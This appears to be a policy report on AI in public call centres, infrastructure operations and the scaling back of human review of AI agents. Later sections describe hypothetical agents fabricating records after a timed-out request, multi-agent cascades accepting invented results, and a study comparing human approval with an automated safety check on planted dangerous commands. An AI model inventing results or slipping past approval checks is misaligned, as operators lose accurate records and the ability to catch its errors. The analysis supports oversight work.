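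Containment can be high with hardly any automation. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) received more than 32 million calls in fiscal year 2024–25, and just over 10 million reached a human agent, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Counting every other call as contained gives a containment rate of more than two thirds. Some of the callers who didn't reach an agent used self-service, but many didn't get through. The CRA's briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), put the number of separate callers at 16 to 17 million a year for 25 to 32 million calls, and attributed the difference to people having to call repeatedly.

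### How Social Security counts its calls

SSA's national number is the largest public example with detailed figures. A table that the Social Security Administration sent to Congress covers the seven months from October 2025 to April 2026:

| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff served the caller | 22.9 million | 47% |
| Self-service handled it | 13.2 million | 27% |
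| Neither (the remainder) | 12.2 million | 25% |

In June the agency announced that its automated system was handling nearly 40% of calls. That is close to the share among callers who got some kind of service (13.2 million of 36 million, or 37%), but well above the share of all calls. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 40% by October and attributes it to call routing as well as voice recognition, though sending a call to the right queue, while useful, does not resolve it.

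The agency also miscounted calls until April 2025. It counted the automated system's responses instead, so a caller who asked three questions could be counted three times, as SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) explains. The table for Congress still shows 24.7 million self-service callers for October 2024 to April 2025, nearly twice as many as a year later. A change in the law led to extra calls early in 2025, but the old counting method probably explains much of the difference. The old method probably also inflates the agency's claim, repeated by the inspector general, that it served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025.

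In another letter to Congress, the Social Security Administration wrote that nearly 90% of calls were "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". The inspector general's figures give a similar share. In fiscal 2025, automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, or about 35 million over the year, and staff called back 23.8 million people. Together these make up about 86% of the 68 million callers served. The 90% therefore seems to be the share of served callers who used self-service or received a callback, whether or not their problems were solved. Because callbacks involve staff, they are also a poor sign of successful automation.

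In an SSA survey, 87% of callers who responded said the agency had solved their problem, but only people who spoke to an employee get that survey. Callers who dealt only with the automated system can leave feedback on a website that covers every kind of service, but the published data contain no resolution rate for them.

#### Shorter waits, and who produced them

The average speed of answer, SSA's main measure of waiting, fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026. The measure counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025 the official average was 7 minutes, but people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes and people who chose a callback waited 62. If the share of callbacks that month was about 72%, as it was over the whole year, people waited roughly 50 minutes on average to speak to someone.

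The inspector general found the published figures accurate as SSA defines them. The National Memo's *Censored Social Security Probe Showed How DOGE Damaged Agency Services*, a strongly partisan piece, relays a Washington Post report that an earlier draft of the audit included a total wait of 46 minutes to more than two hours, and that this figure disappeared after SSA reviewed the draft. That range fits the estimate above. Waiting for a callback is easier than staying on hold, so a fair account would publish both times. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the commissioner changed the published measures because he did not want to discourage people from calling.

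Even on the stricter measures, waits have fallen a lot since early 2025. Automation probably helped, since it took calls that would otherwise have joined the queue, but the timing suggests staff mattered more. The chatbot had been running since April 2025. In July SSA began putting about 1,000 field office employees on the national line each day, alongside some 4,000 regular staff, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. By mid-2026 the agency had moved more than 2,000 people to the phones, according to Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026).

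Those employees were reassigned from other work. Staff in field offices served 11.8 million callers between October 2025 and April 2026, 20% fewer than two years earlier, and about 45% of calls to the offices ended with no service from staff or software. Across the field office lines and the national number, SSA's employees served about 12% more callers than two years earlier, compared with 40% more on the national number alone. The inspector general did not examine whether the reassignments slowed claims or visits.

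### The Canadian test of bots and people

Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, tested both the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA)'s chatbot, Charlie, and its staff. Her office asked Charlie six questions and got two correct answers. Other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly, according to the passage of her report read out in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) reported that the CRA had spent $18 million on Charlie since launching it in 2020.

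Charlie was an old design. Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* points out that it chose from prepared scripts. Hogan told MPs that the CRA had loaded it only with general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with questions about business tax. The result therefore mostly shows how a bot performs when it lacks the relevant information.

The staff also got many general questions wrong. Auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and got accurate replies 17% of the time on individual taxes, 54% on business taxes and 56% on benefits. Callers who asked for an agent in 2024–25 waited about 31 minutes on average. In Castanet's *Tax agency looking at AI, training to help call centre staff*, Hogan said Charlie was "a little more accurate" than the staff on personal taxes. Charlie was tested on six questions, which are far too few to show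 that. It got two right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. The six also included business questions, while the 17% covers only individual taxes.

The CRA replied that four fifths of its calls concern a particular taxpayer's file, and that its own reviewers found 94% of those answers accurate. If both sets of figures are right, overall accuracy was between 79% and 86%. Staff seem fairly reliable when they can read from a record but quite unreliable when they have to explain the rules. Chatbots could help most with explaining the rules, provided somebody keeps their content complete. Staff also had little reason to check their answers, because accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's evaluation score, while keeping to the schedule and the time spent on calls made up 45%.

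#### The newer chatbot

The CRA put a chatbot based on generative AI online on 24 March 2025, The Anchor reported, and later planned to expand its sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. Press accounts often confuse this chatbot with Charlie. Western Standard's *CRA chatbot gave wrong answers 10% of the time* makes this mistake, and its headline figure seems to come from the agency's 90% accuracy target rather than from measured accuracy.

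The internal records quoted in the same article are more useful. By late October 2025, only 36.4% of users who left feedback were satisfied, though the figure for all users may be higher because people with a complaint are more likely to leave feedback. The bot sent some people to obsolete forms and wrongly told others that they could still change their direct deposit details by phone. It could not answer many of the questions people asked, such as whether the agency had received their return. A more accurate model would not have helped these users, because they needed the second service in the table above, looking up their own record, and the bot could offer only the first.

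### Succeeding every time

A support agent handles the same request thousands of times, so it matters whether it succeeds every time or only on average. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, built *τ-bench* (2024) to test this. In each task, a language model plays a shop or airline customer who wants, for example, to exchange a lamp or change a flight. The agent being tested has tools and a written policy on matters such as who may get a refund. At the end, software compares the shop's or airline's database with the correct final state, so an agent that books the wrong flight fails even if it was polite.

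The researchers run each task several times and report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at each task 80% of the time, its pass^4 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

Two agents with the same 80% average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose the first has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its pass^4, the chance that it completes a task four times out of four, is about 41%. If the second always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^4 is 80%. Agents that mix these patterns score between the two. An agency would probably prefer the second agent, because it can find out which requests always fail and send those to staff, whereas any request to the first agent may fail.

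Researchers estimate pass^k for a task as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent completes a task in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the pass^4 estimate for that task is 15/70, or 21%.

In the original tests, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on less than 25% of the shop tasks. A successor, *τ²-bench* (2025), added a telecoms help desk where the customer also has to do things, such as switching off flight mode. Scores on it rose quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 99.3% on the telecoms tasks and 91.9% on the shop tasks. By the reasoning above, its pass^4 would be at least 97% for telecoms and between 71% and 92% for the shop.

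Harder versions appeared in March 2026. *τ-Knowledge* replaces the short policy with a large, untidy collection of bank documents, and the best model completed about a quarter of the tasks at the first attempt. *τ-Voice* replaces typing with speech. A text model completed 85% of the tasks, but voice agents completed 31–51% of the same tasks with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise and a range of accents. Developers have released stronger models since, but these results suggest that government buyers should ask how an agent performs with messy documents and phone-quality audio, which a benefits line has to handle. All these tests use simulated customers, who are probably more patient than real callers under financial stress.

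### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best-known failure of a public chatbot involved wrong answers rather than permissions to act. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners learn the city's rules. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling them they could do things that are illegal in the city. It said that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash.

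Ten journalists at The Markup separately asked an agent about housing vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer. An agent like this would look very consistent on a test of repeat reliability. Repeating a question only detects errors that vary, so someone who knows the law still has to check the answers.

The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings, which told users not to treat the answers as legal advice, even though the tool was meant to explain the rules. Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down as part of his search for budget savings. By then it had been running for more than two years, and nobody has published a count of the business owners who followed its advice.

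### Callers who get stuck

Other failures come from how a phone line is set up. In what it called an unscientific test, AARP rang SSA's number about 25 times in late 2025. On some calls the bot could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, and on others it confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes. When the caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the website, and when the caller repeated the question, it described how to apply.

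Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that a client called to ask whether SSA had processed an overpayment appeal, and the bot gave information about railway pensions instead. She said the bot sometimes treats a question as answered and hangs up. Such a call counts as contained, and the case looks closed. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

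Automation burdens some people more than others. Many of Dama's clients have cognitive or mental health problems and need someone to help them work out what to ask, which a system that waits for a clear question cannot easily do. People who struggle with the website depend more on the phone, and callers with strong accents are likely to have more trouble with speech recognition. Financial Express' *Social Security Administration touts faster service despite losing 7,100 workers; advocates disagree* describes interviews with 52 people from 32 nonprofits who help disabled claimants. Some said that SSA's chatbots often failed on basic questions or sent callers to offices that could not help. These advocates see the cases that have gone wrong, so their experience shows whom the failures affect but not how often they occur among all callers. In Canada, the Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's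 *Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's 2025-2026 annual report highlights surge in complaints* (2026) recommended that the CRA's AI strategy ensure that vulnerable people are treated fairly.

An average resolution rate can easily hide poor service to a minority of callers. Suppose 90% of callers are confident users and the bot solves 50% of their problems, but it solves only 5% of the problems of the other 10%. The overall rate is 45.5%. If the agency improves the bot's rate for confident users to 60% and removes the option of asking for a person, the overall rate rises to 54.5%, but the second group gets no help in 95% of cases. Agencies that publish resolution rates should therefore break them down by age, disability and language where they can, and count how many callers asked for a person and didn't get one.

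### Where automation has helped

Any comparison with human service should also count the people who gave up. About 25 million calls to SSA ended without service in fiscal 2025 because callers hung up, missed the callback or found the queue full. SSA also cancels any callback that staff have not made by the end of the day. Someone who only wants a letter confirming a benefit is better off with an automated line that works outside office hours than with even a helpful employee they cannot reach.

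The strongest evidence of a gain comes from AI that helps staff instead of replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 support workers at a software company as it introduced a tool that suggested replies. The company gave workers the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with similar workers who did not. Workers with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced solved about 30% more. The company is private and has a narrow range of products, and tax law is harder, but the CRA is looking at similar tools for its own staff.

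Some of the simplest gains need no language model. In October 2025 the CRA began letting people who were locked out of their online accounts register again on the website, which it expected to reduce calls by about 300,000 a year. People who use this option regain access the same day, and the agency can check this by seeing whether they sign in.

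## Electricity, water, telecoms and transport: how an agent's fault can reach the physical service

Telecoms companies have gone further than other infrastructure operators in letting AI change live equipment. In electricity, water and transport, the best-known systems read documents, look for defects or propose schedules, and people decide what to do. But a physical service also depends on office IT and on what the people controlling it believe, so an agent can stop the service without sending any commands to operational technology (OT).

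### What operators automate behind the scenes

| Operator | Job | Acts or advises | Published status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, Germany | Adjusts mobile sites during large events | Acts | In use since November 2025 |
| NBN Co, Australia | Corrects weather interference on wireless links | Acts | Passed an industry assessment in June 2026 |
| China Mobile | Diagnoses and repairs network faults | Both | In use in at least two provinces |
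| California Independent System Operator (electricity) | Analyses reports of planned outages | Advises | Pilot announced in July 2025 |
| PJM, US (electricity) | Helps process applications to connect power plants | Advises | Project announced in April 2025 |
| DC Water, Washington | Finds defects in sewer videos | Advises | Introduced around 2020 |
| MTR, Hong Kong (rail) | Schedules night-time engineering work | Drafts the schedule | In use by 2014 |

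Deutsche Telekom's agent, RAN Guardian, monitors the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. It scans public directories and social media to learn where crowds will gather, according to BTW Media's *Deutsche Telekom launches AI RAN Guardian Agent*. It then checks the nearby mobile sites and adjusts any that come under strain. Geelen (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season, 611 sites served about 130 events, and the agent adjusted the five that reached peak load, fewer than 1% of the sites. These are the company's own figures. In the company's launch announcement, Geelen made a smaller claim, describing the agent as "assisting in troubleshooting".

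NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, uses an agent to handle the effects of a weather condition in which the atmosphere bends radio signals. The agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause, applies a fix and can undo that fix. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes that the claim that the agent works without people covers only the "standard operational flow", and suggests asking how often non-standard events happen and who is on duty when they do.

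China Mobile has the largest published numbers. In 2023 its Guangdong subsidiary handled 30,000 fault tickets a month on the links between base stations and the rest of the network, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*. Back-office experts spent 45 minutes on each ticket, or 22,500 hours a month, which is the work of about 140 full-time staff. China Mobile and the equipment maker Huawei built assistants to advise staff, and agents to handle particular kinds of fault. China Mobile reports saving the work of 5,500 people a year, about 10% of the workforce in the areas concerned. Neither company is a neutral judge of the project. More than 100 engineers in the city of Hangzhou were still using the system every day to close tickets.

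Some automatic changes may not involve an agent. T-Mobile's technology chief said in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) that the company made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a severe US winter storm in January 2026. He credited the company's "autonomous network", but the article does not specify which method T-Mobile used, and operators have tuned antennas with ordinary algorithms for years.

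In electricity, the published uses of language models mostly involve paperwork that affects the grid. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would pilot generative AI to analyse reports of lines and power plants going out of service for maintenance. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, announced a project with Google to process applications from new power plants faster. Before a plant connects, engineers simulate whether the grid can carry its output. Software can save weeks by finding missing data in an application, without making any decisions about the grid.

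The water and transport examples are older and do not use a language model to choose steps. DC Water's software checks videos from inside sewers for damage, and staff decide what to repair. New Scientist reported in 2014 that MTR's scheduler planned about 2,600 engineering jobs a week using rules that engineers had given it. Rules suit this job well because they will always catch a clash, such as one crew needing the track's power off while another needs it on, whereas a language model might miss it.

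### The telecoms scale from 0 to 5

TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies and their suppliers, grades network autonomy on six levels:

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People, with monitoring tools |
| 1 | Assisted | Software repeats small tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Software completes some tasks alone under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Software adapts to changes and helps people decide |
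| 4 | High | Software detects, diagnoses, decides and repairs, while people help set the goal |
| 5 | Full | Software does all of this in every situation and sets its own goals |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for oversight. Under TM Forum's definition, as reproduced by Nokia, machines at Level 3 still rely on human oversight, whereas at Level 4 the software makes the decision. Level 4 therefore corresponds roughly to an agent that acts alone, with humans reviewing only exceptions. Telecoms Tech News reported that TeckNexus, a research firm that tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed human review of exceptions.

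A level applies to one job in one part of a network, such as repairing faults in the radio network. An operator that says it has reached Level 4 may therefore have automated only one job out of dozens. Thailand's True, for example, has a score of 4.0 for two processes, the highest any operator has received, according to TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation*.

Most scores are self-assessments. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* analysed those of 45 companies that had used TM Forum's scoring tool since 2024:

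| Job | Average score |
|---|---|
| Saving energy | 3.9 |
| Repairing faults | 2.7 |
| Changing equipment or configuration | 1.9 |

The low score for configuration changes is somewhat reassuring, since a wrong change can spread through a network. But Bain attributes the score to old software and equipment from many suppliers rather than to caution, so it may rise.

TM Forum has offered independent checks since June 2025, when it announced a validation service (*DTW Ignite*, 2025). By June 2026 it had issued 40 validations to 17 operators. In China the checks can now include tests on live networks, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation*. An audit can confirm that an operator applied the scale correctly, but the scale itself is imprecise. Fierce Network reported that TM Forum found its own scoring tool too subjective and is revising it.

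Estimates for whole networks vary, but they are much lower than the scores in press releases. TM Forum puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3, Bain puts most at Levels 1 to 2, and the consultancy Accenture found 79% at Level 0 or 1. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people, 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. In a sample that size, the difference is two or three people.

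Bain also reports that the average score of tested jobs rose 1.1 points to 3.7 between 2024 and 2025. Operators choose which jobs to test, so some of that rise could come from testing easier ones. Comparing scores for the same job is more reliable. For repairing radio faults, the Thai operator AIS scored 3.2 in October 2024 and 3.8 in November 2025.

### A changed setting in office IT

OT often relies on services that the IT department runs, such as the staff directory, the network's clocks, or the firewall between the office and the control room. An agent with permission to change these services can disable an OT system that it has no information about.

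Suppose a water company has an agent that closes login accounts nobody has used for 90 days, a sensible security rule. One of these accounts belongs to the backup control server, which signs in only when the main server is down. The agent closes it, gets no errors and records a success. Four months later, the main server fails during a storm. The backup can't sign in, so the control room can no longer monitor 60 pumping stations, and the company has to send crews to run them by hand.

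This mistake is harder to catch than the one in the tax agency's outage, where the damage appeared within 20 minutes. The sign-in log doesn't distinguish an abandoned account from an emergency one, and a technician asked to approve the closure would see the same 90 days without a sign-in. The agent needs a list of what the control systems depend on. Better still, the company can give OT a separate directory that the agent has no permission to change.

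### A lost business system

In May 2021 criminals encrypted part of the office IT of Colonial Pipeline, whose 5,500-mile system carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attack did not involve AI, and there is no evidence that the criminals reached the computers that control the pumps. Colonial shut the pipeline anyway and began restarting it five days later, by which time many petrol stations had run dry.

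Colonial said it shut down the pipeline as a precaution, to stop the attack from spreading. People briefed on the matter told CNN that another reason was that the billing system was down and the company feared it could not work out what customers owed. Both reasons may be true. Colonial moves about 2.5 million barrels a day of fuel that belongs to other companies, so five days of deliveries without records would have left some 12.5 million barrels to trace to their owners.

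An agent could cause a similar loss without any attacker, for example by deleting the metering database or corrupting customers' orders. The pumps would still work, but a manager would stop them, judging it worse to run without records. An operator that checks only whether its agents can reach OT would miss this danger. It also needs to ask how many hours the service can safely run without each business system, and what its staff would use instead.

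### Wrong information in the control room

An agent that only advises can still cause a stoppage if a controller acts on its mistake. Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts and is served by four power lines that can each carry 500. Grid operators plan so that the system survives the sudden loss of any one line. With one line out for maintenance, losing another leaves two, which can still carry 1,000 megawatts.

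Now an agent summarises the maintenance requests and gets one date wrong, so two jobs that fall on the same day seem to be a week apart. The controller approves both. On the day, the two remaining lines carry the load and nothing seems wrong until lightning disables one of them. The last line can carry only 500 megawatts, so the operator has to cut off customers using 400 megawatts.

Prior approval did not help, because the person approved an accurate plan for the wrong dates. Checking the plan against the original requests would have caught the error, as would control-room software that recalculates the safety margin from live measurements. A second program that read the agent's summary would have repeated the mistake.

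### What the OT principles recommend

Nine agencies from seven countries set out the main official advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It is voluntary, and it covers all machine learning as well as agents. The agencies sort AI by where it sits in an operator's systems, using a standard industrial model whose layers have nothing to do with TM Forum's levels:

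| Layer | What is there | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sensors, pumps, local controllers | Small predictive models, if any |
| 2–3 | Control rooms and site-wide monitoring | Predictive models that spot faults and advise |
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents |

A predictive model learns from readings such as temperature and vibration, and produces a number or an alert. That output can be wrong, but the model does not choose its own next step. Language models can invent facts, and the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

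The agencies suggest that the control network push copies of its data outwards so that agents in the office layers remain useful. An agent can then study a pump's readings without having a connection through which it, or someone who has taken it over, could send commands back. This blocks the direct path to the pump, but it doesn't protect the billing system, and an agent can still give a controller bad advice when the data is accurate.

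Where AI does control equipment, the agencies advise operators to limit what it can do without a human in the loop. They cite safety and the delay before anyone notices a problem, during which it can grow. A person is too slow to approve changes that must happen within seconds, so for those the agencies suggest fixed safety limits, readings from independent sensors, and an automatic return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI's performance drops too low.

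By this standard, telecoms operators are fairly bold when they let agents act alone. But an antenna setting is easier to reverse than a dose of chlorine, and most bad settings only slow people's phones. A failed repair would be more serious if it cut off emergency calls.

Operators may also acquire AI unintentionally, because some control devices now have it built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore advise buyers to demand details of every AI feature, the right to switch it off, and a warning if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice. They also recommend first considering whether an established tool would do the job.

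### Agents that believe each other

Telecom operators are beginning to use groups of agents that pass work to one another. Deutsche Telekom planned the first production releases of such a system, MINDR, for later in 2026. China Mobile, Huawei and others launched an open-source project to let maintenance agents work together, according to Developing Telecoms' *OpenAN project aims to enable O&M agent collaboration in autonomous networks* (2026).

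The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical failure in a group of AI agents, where one plans, one looks things up and one carries out the work. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan and hand vague tasks back and forth, until the extra traffic strains the system. Some requests fail, agents invent the missing results, and other agents accept these as true. One agent then picks a faulty or malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back to the rest.

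A false record could spread through a maintenance department without any malicious tool. Suppose an agent requests a pump's inspection record, the request times out, and the agent writes "inspected in May, no defects" anyway. The planning agent then moves the pump to the bottom of its list, the work-order agent closes the repair job, and the stores agent cancels the spare part. An engineer who looks up the pump finds four records that agree, all based on the invented inspection result.

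The agencies recommend confirming important outputs against several sources and suggest using redundant agents that check each other. This cross-checking works best if the agents' errors are independent. If each agent is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second agent repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 3% of cases. Two copies of the same model reading the same record would probably be closer to 3%.

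### Many operators, one supplier

A fault at a shared supplier can disrupt operators that otherwise have no connection with each other. The clearest example is the July 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which also involved no AI agent. CrowdStrike, a security software company, sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing as they restarted, and staff had to repair them one at a time.

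Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking system could not catch up with the disruption. The planes were fine, but as at Colonial, the loss of an office system stopped a physical service.

CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the main program, but the faulty file was a type of update that went to everyone at once. Similarly, an operator may keep its AI model on one version and assume that nothing will change, while the supplier updates the safety filters or search tools around it. A decline in the model's answers may also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because the model would keep answering.

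Sharing a supplier can make operators' failures coincide without making them more frequent. Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance a year of losing their agents for a day. That gives an average of one operator outage every ten years, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the chance in any year that two operators fail on the same day is about one in 80,000. If all ten use the same model and fail only when it does, the chance that they all fail together is 1% a year. Utilities usually help one another in emergencies, but if all ten lost their agents at once, no neighbour would have spare staff to send.

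This concentration already exists on a small scale. Deutsche Telekom built both RAN Guardian and MINDR on Google's Gemini models, and Geelen reports that the operator is extending RAN Guardian to its companies in Croatia and the Czech Republic.

### When the model is no longer available

An operator can also lose access to a model that works well. Suppliers regularly retire old versions, and governments can intervene. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. Departments that relied on the products, such as Defense, had six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the order. Within a few weeks, an agency could have had to plan to remove a model and then to keep it, for reasons unrelated to its own work.

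The order did not apply to private utilities, but it shows that a dispute between a supplier and a government can affect customers who have no part in it. CISA and its partners also warn that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments against a customer's interests. A buyer may not know which model a product contains, so the agencies advise asking suppliers which models they use and where those models run.

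Switching an agent to a new model usually takes more than changing a setting, because the agent's instructions and approval rules may have been tuned to the old model's behavior. An operator can prepare by keeping a few hundred past cases with known correct outcomes and testing the replacement on them. It can also run a model on its own servers, which protects against a sudden cut-off but means the operator has to maintain the system.

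#### Going back to manual work

The last resort is for people to do the work themselves, which requires enough staff with the right skills. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output by other means, such as separate sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

A staff shortage is easier to calculate than a loss of skill, and just as easy to overlook. If agents took over half of the 30,000 monthly tickets in Guangdong and the company moved half of its 140 experts to other work, losing the agents would leave 70 people to do the work of 140. The backlog would grow by about 500 tickets a day, even if the remaining staff still knew how to fix every fault.

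Colonial's shutdown shows that this problem can arise without AI. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fining the company nearly $1 million, alleging among other things that it had failed to plan adequately for manual shutdown and restart. A written plan is not enough on its own, but an operator can test its fallback by switching the agent off for one ordinary shift every few months and measuring how far behind the staff fall.

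### Whether it has happened

Neither set of official guidance cites a case in which an operator's own AI agent stopped a physical service, and the telecoms companies described above report none, though such cases may have occurred. The best-documented interruption linked to a company's own agent, at Amazon Web Services, affected a tool for tracking spending.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) nevertheless predicted in February that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The announcement contains an analyst's reasoning and a hypothetical example, in which a model mistakes electricity demand for instability and cuts off whole regions, but no data, method or probability. It also does not define how large or how long a shutdown would have to be. Gartner sells advice to the security chiefs it is addressing.

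The forecast covers every kind of AI in physical systems, so it could come true because of a simple predictive model, with no agent involved. Its main recommendation, an override that only authorised staff can use, is sensible whether or not the forecast comes true. But an override on the control system would not have helped in any of the three routes above, because the agent's mistake was outside that system.

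The same feature makes such stoppages hard to count. An investigator may trace a blackout to a controller's decision and record human error, without asking whether an agent supplied the date the controller relied on. Another may trace a failed backup to a closed account and record an IT fault, without asking whether an agent closed it.

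## How human review is being reduced, and what the remaining review catches

Agencies count on people to catch an agent's mistakes, but a person who approves every action can easily become the slowest and most expensive part of the process. This gives agencies good reason to review less. Whether they can do so safely depends on which actions people still review and how many of the errors in those actions they notice.

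### From approving everything to checking samples

| Form of review | What a person sees | Closest public-sector example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each action, before it takes effect | The State Department's help-desk project |
| Approval of costly actions | Actions above a set level of risk or cost, before they take effect | A Secret Service official's idea for security alerts |
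| Supervision by exception | Cases that a rule or the agent flags | NBN Co's network repair agent |
| Audit of samples | A selection of finished cases | Quality control of US food aid |

Only two of these examples are working systems. The State Department has promised that a person will review every automated decision, but its project began only in July 2026. The Secret Service official was describing a possibility. Australia's government-owned NBN Co lets its agent repair wireless links on its own in standard cases.

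US states decide who gets food aid from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and auditors later re-examine some of the cases. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) uses the resulting data to find where mistakes are common, such as unreported income and wrongly applied deductions. Although this example involves no agents, an agency could audit an agent in the same way. The audit would come too late for most of the people affected, but it would show the agency what to fix.

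Reviewers can also end up with less time for each action even if the rules don't change and the log still records a name and an approval every time. At two minutes per action, one person can approve 240 actions in an eight-hour day. Ten people who have to approve 5,000 actions a day have about 58 seconds for each, and five people have about 29.

Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs were under similar pressure in early 2025, when they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. An agency that agrees with Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture that keeping a person in the loop is no longer practical would do better to change its review rule than to ignore it, because a written rule for reviewing less at least specifies which actions still need a careful look. An agency can check whether reviewers are actually examining cases by measuring how long they keep each one open before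 approving it.

### The case for reviewing less

The argument for supervision by exception has four premises: most actions are low-risk, errors can be undone, software can recognise the risky cases, and staff freed from routine approvals will examine those cases better. If all four hold, reviewing fewer actions could be both safer and cheaper than approving every one.

#### Most actions are low-risk

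Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest published measurement, supports this. Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where it is usually easy to restore an earlier version, so the share of irreversible actions may well be higher in a benefits office.

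Even at that low rate, an agency's agent that makes 5,000 tool calls a day would make 40 irreversible ones, or about 10,000 in a working year. Claude also judged each call separately, which misses harm from combinations of calls, such as two routine grants of access that are dangerous only together.

#### Errors can be undone

Many agent errors can be reversed, but somebody has to notice them first. Suppose an agent wrongly stops one more person's benefit each day, and the agency restores each payment as soon as the person gets through to complain, which takes three weeks on average. Even if restoring a payment takes only a minute, about 21 people are going without their benefit at any time. Some of them will miss rent while they wait, and restoring the payment won't reverse an eviction.

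An error may draw no complaints if it is in the recipient's favour or affects something rarely used, like the water company's backup login that an agent closed four months before a storm. When agencies classify an action as reversible, they should therefore record how long an error is likely to go unnoticed, as well as whether a command exists to reverse the action.

#### Software can recognise the risky cases

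Some risky actions are easy to recognise by type. A rule can stop every database deletion or every payment above $10,000 without judging each case. In the MeriTalk and ICF survey, 42% of federal IT decision-makers wanted approval thresholds based on risk, cost or public impact before letting agents coordinate work across systems or teams.

A dangerous action is harder to recognise when it belongs to a routine type. The best data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask the user to approve them. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several of its plans and published a study to justify the change.

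In the study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked it in 937, or 89%.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

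Anthropic sells the product, and testers may care less about a practice environment than about their own files. Its announcement also omits how often the check blocks safe commands, which an agency would need to know to plan its staffing. A larger problem for government is that the planted commands were visibly dangerous. If an agent changes the bank details of the wrong Maria Garcia, the command looks just like a correct one, and only someone who compares it with the original request can see the mistake.

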